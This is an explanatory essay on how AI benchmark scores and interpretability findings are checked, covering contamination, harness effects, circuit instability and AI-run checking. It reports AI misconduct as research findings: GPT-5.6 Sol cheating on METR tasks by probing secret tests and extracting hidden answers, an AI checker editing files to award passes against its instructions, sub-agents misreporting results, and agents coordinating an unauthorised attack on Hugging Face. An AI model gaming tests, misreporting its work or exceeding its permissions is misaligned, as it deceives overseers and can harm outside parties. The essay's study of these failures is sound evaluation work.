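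Related questions make a benchmark score less precise. If a benchmark asks five questions about each of 100 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong, so the 500 questions provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same passage, the standard error of the score is about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the answers were independent.

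None of these calculations accounts for faulty items, so a score with a narrow error bar can still be badly wrong. The standard error of an 80% score on SWE-bench Verified is under two points, but OpenAI's audit found faults affecting at least 16% of the test.

### Varying the prompt, the harness and the analysis

A model's score also depends on how the testers ask the questions. According to Ryan's account of Anthropic's advice, results can change with the order of the answer options, or when testers replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. A checker can try several reasonable versions of the questions and report the range of scores.

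The harness can affect scores much more. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

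Both scores can be correct. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with a rival, unless the rival also had a harness suited to it. The higher one shows how well a system built on Astra can solve these puzzles. Reporting only that "Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" leaves out the harness, which produced a third of the score. This omission can be worse in a safety test, where a weak harness may hide a dangerous ability.

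Results also depend on analytical choices made after the test. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, then finding the length at which the curve passes 50%. In March 2026 METR published a correction to its statistical modelling that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, so a 20% cut equals about five or six weeks of progress. A change of that size barely affects the claim that horizons were growing quickly, but it could easily change a claim about which of two similar models was ahead.

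### Reading the transcripts

A model can also pass a test without doing the task as intended. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Copied fixes pass the tests, so detecting them requires checking the steps a model took as well as its score.

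This problem strongly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

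METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. If time horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

How to count a cheating run depends on the claim being checked. A manager who wants to know whether Sol will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. For someone who wants to know whether Sol *could* do the job honestly, a cheating run is closer to missing data, because the model never made an honest attempt. Leaving the run out can still bias the result, since a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For someone worried about what a model might do to a computer network, finding an exploit demonstrates skill. METR was right to say that the measurement depended heavily on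 this choice, and quoting only one of the three figures hides that main finding.

People who check transcripts can miss some cheating, and METR believes that the wording of its prompts may also affect how often a model cheats. Chen and colleagues say that leading developers now often release only summaries of a model's written reasoning, which gives outsiders less to inspect. METR, however, had access to Sol's raw reasoning. Long runs also produce more text than people can read, so evaluators increasingly rely on AI tools, which also need checking.

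### Looking for the test in the training data

Models are trained on large collections of public text and code, which may include the benchmark. To look for this *contamination* in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem and the official solution, and 15 turns with each model to draw out details that could come only from that model's training. One AI judge rated how much the model revealed, another checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

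All three models could reproduce either the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only the ID of one problem, Gemini produced the wording of its description and the exact code change. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it, because a model may recognise a problem it could have solved anyway. A better clue to the gain is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, in at least one case after recalling a detail from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the improvement in the best reported score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

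Failing to find contamination is weaker evidence than finding it, because the model may have learned something useful that the questioner couldn't draw out. Writing new problems of the same kind and checking whether the score drops is often more informative.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A benchmark may have sound items, no leaks and be honestly run, yet still measure the wrong thing. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, summarises *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About half of the papers didn't clearly define what their benchmark was meant to measure. Few used statistics to compare models, and the vast majority fell short of good practice in at least one of five areas. Many papers therefore give readers too little information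 to judge whether the scores mean what they seem to. The review doesn't show that most of the scores are wrong, because it assessed how researchers had designed and justified their benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues describe several ways to gather evidence of construct validity. Researchers can check whether a benchmark agrees with other tests of the same ability and whether its tasks resemble real use. They can also study the errors. A model may fail a reasoning test only because it can't produce the data format that the grader expects, which a separate test of formatting would reveal. Researchers can also make small changes that wouldn't trouble a person, such as adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem. If the score drops sharply, the model probably wasn't using the general method that the test was meant to detect.

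Safety tests have the same difficulty. Many count how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Anthropic points out that a model could score well on such a test by refusing every conversation about suicide, and so fail people who need help. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, and testing long conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. This advice is sensible, but a developer who follows it still needs an independent check, because the developer chooses which harms to test and what counts as a failure.

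The time horizon is more disputed than most measures. Its tasks are mostly software work that a computer can grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this selects for tidy problems, and that figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI show much shorter horizons in messy research work. Those figures need checking too, but his point about selection doesn't depend on them.

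METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid growth in the original measure therefore seems real for tasks with checkable answers, but it is a poor basis for claims about research that depends on judgement.

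A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of this influencing Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

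### What a failed check leaves standing

In the same OpenAI study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate of bad behaviour. Evaluation results that fail a check are often still partly usable in this way, and which part is usable depends on the kind of fault.

Benchmark faults that affect every model equally tend not to change the ranking. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and two models solve 80% and 60% of the rest. They will score 56% and 42%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14, but the better model is still ahead. Contamination is more likely to change the ranking, because one developer's training data may contain more of the answers than another's.

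A large difference in scores can also be informative when a benchmark's faults make a small one meaningless. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones to reach 80.3%, perhaps because the tests were lax or because the models knew or copied the official fix. But even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, at least 27 points of the gain would have come from the other tasks. Some of that may also be copying, so it doesn't prove that programming ability improved by 27 points. A large real improvement is still the most likely explanation for much of the gain, and testing models on new, unpublished problems would be a good way to check. With so many broken tasks, though, a score of 80% is almost no evidence that a model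 is a better programmer than one scoring 78%.

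## How are interpretability findings checked, and how do they fare?

An interpretability finding is an explanation of what happens inside a model. Usually nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers can't check the finding against an answer key, as they can with a benchmark (even if some of the key's answers are wrong). They have to test it indirectly, for example by checking whether the same method gives an equally convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing.

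### How researchers find features and circuits

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that breaks the activations down into *features*. There may be tens of thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time. The researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages are mostly hostile film reviews, the label might be "negative sentiment".

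To find a circuit, researchers interfere with a model's components and see how its output changes. *Ablation* replaces a component's activity with zero or an average value, while *patching* replaces it with activity from a run on different text. Many studies use a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A researcher runs the model again with the names changed, copies one component's activity from that run into the original one, and calculates:

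importance = output score after patching − output score before patching

The output score could be how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". If patching a component changes this a lot, the component matters for this sentence. The researcher averages the effects over many sentences and keeps the components, or the connections between them, with the largest effects. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has more than 32,000 connections, so researchers usually estimate the effects with a faster approximation.

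Both methods search so widely that they can produce convincing explanations for noise. Among thousands of features, for example, some will match almost any pattern by chance.

### Looking where there is nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the scanner measures many points and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests.

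*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does something similar with BERT, an early language model, after setting all its weights at random. The network had learned nothing, but across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations appeared to correlate significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations could predict the sentiment with some accuracy.

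These two results have different causes. The correlations, like the salmon result, come from running many tests without correcting for them. A researcher who tests 200 correlations at a 5% false-positive rate should expect about ten to pass by chance, and a standard correction would remove them. The probe's success probably isn't luck. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful" even though the network computes nothing about sentiment.

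A *null baseline*, the result a method gives where there is nothing to find, can expose both problems. The researcher runs the whole analysis on several randomised copies of the network and compares the results with those from the real network. If the real network beats all *B* copies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 ÷ (*B* + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 5%. For narrower questions, the researcher can randomise a single block of the network to test whether it contributes anything, or shuffle the labels to test whether the probe would find a pattern in any set of labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that comparing probes with randomised networks eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

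The paper also collects earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. A trained network may still contain the structure researchers report, but a plausible explanation is not enough evidence for it.

Checkers can also randomise the task. One researcher replicated 2025 work in which Gao and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights set to zero, then removed components to leave small, readable circuits. The researcher used the same method to look for a circuit for an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method produced a circuit with about 30 components and over 95% accuracy. A circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten components, so the method did distinguish the two tasks to some extent. But there was no reason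 for the original model to have learned the absurd task, and the search had evidently assembled a circuit for it from whatever components were available.

### Controlling false discoveries

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows a statistical method called *knockoffs* to judge which of a network's features to believe. Comparing the network with randomised copies doesn't show this. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features at one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested which of them carried information about sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

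For each feature, the method creates a knockoff, an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about sentiment. A classifier then learns to predict sentiment from the real and artificial features together. Each real feature gets a score *W*, the size of the classifier's weight on the feature minus the size of its weight on the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by some margin *t* is therefore a good estimate of how many useless ones win by that margin:

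estimated share of false discoveries = (1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) ÷ (number with *W* ≥ *t*)

The researcher chooses the smallest margin that keeps this share below a target. Enkhbayar set a target of 10%, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have lost by the same margin, because a twelfth would have pushed the estimate just over 10%.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations is too strong, because a feature can go unselected when the data are too weak or when a similar feature is selected in its place. The 10% limit is also an average over many such studies, and it depends on how well the knockoffs imitate real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which only roughly matches features that may be inactive most of the time.

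Passing this test also doesn't rule out a dead salmon. Features of a random network could have a real statistical association with sentiment, for the same reason that the probe worked on BERT. Knockoffs only control for chance associations, so researchers still need a null baseline to find out whether training produced the feature, and an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

### Changing the proposed mechanism

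If a feature represents the sea, turning it up should make the model write about the sea, and turning it off should make it harder for the model to do so. Researchers call turning a feature up *steering*. A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but a failed one is ambiguous because networks often have several routes to the same behaviour. When a researcher turns off one component, others may compensate (the "hydra effect").

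Attempts to repeat steering results have had mixed success. One team tried to replicate Anthropic's main findings on sparse autoencoders using open-source ones for Llama 3.1, a Meta model. The team reproduced the basic result, since it could extract features and steer with them. But steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. The team also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. It concluded that current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

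Some of the weakness may come from how researchers choose features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words associated with a feature match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on the model's output. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that labelling features differently brought steering up to the level of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses relatively little compute, on a comparison where sparse autoencoders had previously done badly.

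A failed steering test may therefore mean that the label is wrong, since researchers usually base labels on what activates a feature. But a better label doesn't fully resolve the concerns of the team that worked on Llama 3.1, because steering can match another method on average and still fail unpredictably in some contexts.

### Trying new inputs

An explanation should predict what the model does with text that wasn't used to find it. The replication of Gao and colleagues' work tested this. The researcher searched for circuits using sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could work equally well by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

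Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 searches from different random starting points, 77 produced a circuit that did well on the original sentences, but many of those circuits failed almost completely on the new ones. The failing circuits were small and readable, but they described something the model wasn't doing.

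Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made a much milder change by randomly resampling the same data 100 times and searching for a circuit with each resample, across three language tasks and three models. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Circuits were more stable when the team paraphrased the prompts (0.80) or generated new datasets of the same kind (0.79).

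Much of the instability comes from the importance scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact importance of a connection typically varied between inputs by about half its average value. With the usual fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. Circuits were also less stable in the larger Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for using these methods on the most capable models.

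Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. They acknowledge that the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could still score low if its less important connections keep changing.

### Letting the analysis vary

Researchers also have to choose how to ablate components, how to combine importance scores and where to set the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues varied these settings while keeping the data fixed. In one comparison on an instruction-trained Llama 3.2 1B, two reasonable settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Yet the circuits were about equally faithful to the full model, giving different answers from it on 20% and 19% of inputs.

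Statisticians call an explanation *non-identifiable* if the evidence can't distinguish it from its rivals, even with more data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the field's deepest problem and recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the variation could come from small samples and rough approximations.

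*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much these choices affect the conclusion a reader would draw. The study is about whether a company could use a circuit to explain its system to regulators under the EU AI Act. For that use, two competent analysts who examine the same system should give compatible explanations.

Mahale preregistered an analysis of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The plan covered seven choices, including the circuit-finding method, the type of ablation, the metric for scoring circuits and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. This gave 18,480 combinations, or *specifications*. One of the seven circuit-finding methods crashed every time because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the cut-off. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program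 turned it into a claim about the circuit's size and where in the model the behaviour is located.

The main result is the *flip rate*, the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different claims. Imagine that ten analysts study a model, and six locate a behaviour in its early layers while four locate it in its late layers. There are 45 possible pairs of analysts, and 6 × 4 = 24 of them disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. In general, if *N* analyses produce several different claims, and *n* is the number that produce a particular claim:

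flip rate = 1 − (sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all the claims) ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1))

For the ten analysts this is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9), which is again 53%. A random pair is more likely to disagree than to agree, even though most of the analysts agree on the early layers.

In Mahale's study the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim was that a large circuit in the early layers produced the behaviour, which 41.1% of specifications gave, followed by a small circuit in the late layers, at 28.5%. Even Mahale's most lenient standard for evidence that a company could file would require 80% of specifications to give the same claim.

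Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size, as these results show:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Claim about layers only | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size and claim about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, same circuit size | 42.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Even when size can't affect the claim, more than a quarter of pairs disagree about where in the model the behaviour is located. Circuits from the search are still more stable overall than random circuits of equal size, so the search does find something. But among circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, the random ones disagree less often. A random circuit of 1,000 connections or more touches every component of the model, so it always leads to the same claim, and that agreement isn't evidence about how the model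 works.

The 73.2% figure counts every surviving specification equally, but analysts tend to use familiar settings, so it is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. One scoring metric accounted for a quarter of the planned specifications but 52% of the claims, because the cut-off eliminated most of the circuits scored by the other three. A third of the claims also came from circuits with only ten connections. The smallest circuits got about half of the examples right, and many analysts would reject circuits with accuracy that low.

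The study is also a single-author preprint on one task and one small, old model. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160M, but had not done so by the August 2026 version. Méloux and colleagues' results support the same conclusion and cover more models and tasks. But both studies could share an error because they use the same family of fast approximations.

### Two explanations of one mechanism

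Conflicting explanations have also passed peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how papers by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. Both seemed credible, and a third paper later found that each was partly right and that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

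Someone who read only one of the papers would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Reproducing either experiment probably would not have helped, because each team could have been right about its own measurements. The third team could see where the two explanations agreed only after putting them into a common framework.

Lan and colleagues want this kind of checking to become routine. They propose a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, partial results and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Over time, the community would turn lessons from these posts into guidelines for auditors, such as testing a method on random networks and reporting the cases where it failed. Auditors would also trace which earlier claims and experiments each new claim depends on. They sensibly treat the guidelines as minimum requirements, since a study can pass a checklist and still be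 wrong. The platform would need many researchers to contribute.

### Testing against a known answer and on other models

A method is easier to check on a mechanism that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies Anthropic's circuit-tracing method to a task where GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and must supply a later year. Hanna and colleagues had partly worked out the mechanism through laborious experiments in 2023. They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

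Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its own version of Anthropic's tool, which breaks the model's computation into features and traces how they affect one another. The tool found relevant features without the laborious experiments, including several that promote large numbers. But the mechanism looked less clean than the one Hanna and colleagues described. One of the most influential features mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

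Goodfire thinks the results validate the tool's ability to find interesting structure, which seems fair. They are weaker evidence that the tool recovers the right mechanism, because Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt and then hand-picked clear or interesting ones to describe. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit, which would be easy to check.

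Other findings are about models whose mechanisms nobody knows. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity at each layer tends to affect the words a model produces then or later. They call the patterns it picks out the J-space. These patterns seem to work like a shared memory for ideas the model is reasoning with but hasn't yet expressed. The researchers compare this to the "global workspace" in a leading neuroscientific theory of consciousness.

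Much of the evidence comes from interventions. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5's pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model said that the animal that spins webs has six legs instead of eight. Anthropic also reports that when it prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, however, swaps in one systematic test produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength.

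At least one outside replication exists. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was one of several experts Anthropic invited to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. He is convinced that models have some internal space for intermediate results and that the lens helps to read it. He is less sure about the detailed properties that Gurnee and colleagues describe, and he takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

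This is a valuable check because Nanda works for a competitor and used a different model. It is less independent than it could be, since Anthropic invited and published the commentary and Nanda already suspected such a space existed. His success suggests the finding generalises, but it can't confirm the specific results on Claude, whose weights outsiders don't have.

Smaller checks have been less conclusive. *J-Space* ran the spider example on Google's Gemma 3 4B and found "spiders" in the middle layers, but didn't try changing it. In a forum comment, another researcher described testing the lens on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes followed a planted hint without mentioning it. The lens was no better at detecting this than counting words in the model's written reasoning. That was one test on a small model, but it fits Nanda's expectation that the lens will be good for suggesting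 hypotheses and will produce many false positives.

### Before a finding can support a safety claim

A feature or circuit can be a useful lead before it has passed any of these checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements for this reason. If a developer wants to base a safety claim on a finding, the finding needs a null baseline, an analysis plan fixed in advance and a replication by outsiders. Which other checks it needs depends on how the claim uses it.

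Suppose a developer monitors a feature labelled "deception" and argues that the model was honest in testing because the feature stayed inactive. The developer needs to know how often the feature misses deception. It doesn't need a unique explanation of how deception works, and it doesn't matter much whether the feature is good for steering. It should measure the miss rate on confirmed cases of deception that weren't used to find the feature, using the model it plans to release. If the feature is active in 45 of 50 such cases, the measured miss rate is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be 20%. The feature should also detect deception that someone simply reading the transcript would miss, or it adds nothing to the claim.

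A developer that says it has removed a dangerous ability by disabling a circuit needs stronger evidence, because the model may use another circuit that produces the same ability. The developer would have to show that the ability does not return when testers try different prompts, give the model better tools or train it further, and that other reasonable search methods don't find another working circuit.

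Claims about why a model acted as it did, such as the explanations that Mahale imagines companies giving to regulators, depend most on the choice of analysis. If defensible settings lead to different explanations, the developer should report every explanation, and the safety claim should rely only on what the explanations have in common.

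## Can AI systems do the checking?

The checks described so far take skilled people hours or weeks, and AI systems now produce findings much faster than that. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Reviewers were already struggling in 2014 and 2021, when the conference had two committees judge the same papers and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only the acceptances.

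Researchers have therefore started using AI systems as checkers too. But the checker may make the same mistakes as the system that produced the result, especially if both are the same model. Passing the check is then little evidence that the result is correct, as with the probe whose tests all shared its flaw.

### Rerunning the research

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. It uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They tested it on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten that tried to repeat a published study and ten that worked on an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers produced the other ten.

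MechEvalAgent applies a three-part checklist. For coherence, it compares the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another. For reproducibility, it runs the code, then has the same model try to repeat the work in a fresh session, using the plan and code but not the report. A separate agent compares the new results with the reported ones, allowing a 5% difference. For generality, it tests whether the finding holds on another model or new data. The generality test is very easy to pass because one successful example is enough.

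Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The team ran each evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, and the reproducibility items include minor faults such as repeated blocks of code, so these rates don't mean that most of the findings were false. The most common coherence fault was a lack of error bars or any other measure of uncertainty, which affected all 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human ones.

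Some faults were more serious. One agent concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit for the task with Mary and John, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Another agent calculated a score of 0.66 on only the first 20 examples, without saying so. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the whole dataset. The human expert who checked that project missed the discrepancy.

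Three experts, who also co-wrote the study, applied the same checklist as MechEvalAgent, with one expert per project. The system agreed with them on more than 80% of the judgements. Much of that agreement depended on running the code. Agreement fell to about 45% on average in versions that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it.

The failures are more informative than the overall agreement, because two checkers can agree often just by passing most items. The experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 118, including 67 (77%) of those the experts found. If it also caught 77% of the failures the experts missed, its 51 extra failures imply that the experts missed about 66, so both missed roughly 15. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for a person to notice may be hard for the system too. However, some of the 51 may be false alarms.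 The experts rated the system's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they often disagreed with it about whether repeated code was a fault.

MechEvalAgent was also sometimes too lenient. In early runs it occasionally edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team restricted its access to the files and tracked changes to them. Bai and colleagues also noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to use ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass.

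### Testing a claim from scratch

Rerunning a project's code can reproduce its mistakes. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mechanist, their AI system for interpretability research, could design its own experiments instead. They gave it the main claim from each of 16 recent papers, but not the papers or their code.

Three human experts scored the resulting experiments on data use, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist's average scores ranged from 83% to 92%, about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's. One of Claude Code's mistakes was replacing an experiment's required steering method with a different one. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also ranked Mechanist first, but their scores differed less between the systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the human experts were more sensitive to subtle errors of method.

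These scores measure how well the systems did the experiments, so an 87% score doesn't mean that 87% of the claims were true. All 16 claims came from published papers, so the test can't show how often Mechanist would reject a false one. A system that tended to confirm whatever claim it received could still score well. A better test would include false claims that sounded equally plausible.

### When matching the published answer misleads

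Many tests of AI systems that do research, including part of the scoring for Mechanist, compare their conclusions with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that this can be a poor measure of correctness. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component does in six circuits that people had already analysed. GPT-5 then judged which published explanation each of the agent's explanations matched. The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, but the researchers found several problems when they looked more closely.

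The published explanation may be incomplete or wrong. An earlier study had described one component of the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous *token* (a word or part of a word). Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that gave a different explanation would have lost marks for disagreeing with this doubtful one.

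Comparing conclusions also doesn't measure how a system reached them. The agent designed experiments to test its own hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls for each component. A simpler version received one fixed batch of results and answered immediately. The two scored about the same, even though only the agent had tried to rule out other explanations.

The model may also have memorised the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John task, without any experiments, it listed the components and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude's memorisation was easy to miss because it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, usually didn't use the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For less familiar circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible explanation because researchers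 have documented only a few kinds of behaviour.

The team mixed scrambled values into the experimental results to see how much Claude relied on memory. Accuracy fell sharply once scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Less scrambling made little difference, either because Claude remembered the answer or because enough of the real pattern was still visible.

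This is also a concern for Mechanist, since withholding a paper doesn't remove what a model learned from it in training. Using recent papers reduces the risk, and using unpublished claims nearly eliminates it.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the test can show whether a system has grouped similar components together. Human experts' groupings scored better than random ones on all five circuits tested, and the AI systems' groupings usually scored in between. But the test doesn't check whether the system has described a group's job correctly, and the team presents it only as a proof of concept.

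### Judging whether research is any good

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

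The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault that the team had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

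The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same faults, including hand-picked test cases and overly broad conclusions. These reviewers were milder, usually recommending a "weak reject", and listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

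Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. The human reviews had limitations too, because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches.

AI checking worked better on narrower questions. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which smaller agents invented or misreported results. The main agents supervising them had instructions to double-check their work, and caught all five. In the project on tables, a test on a second model seemed to overturn the paper's main finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

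### Reading what people don't have time to read

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They therefore gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

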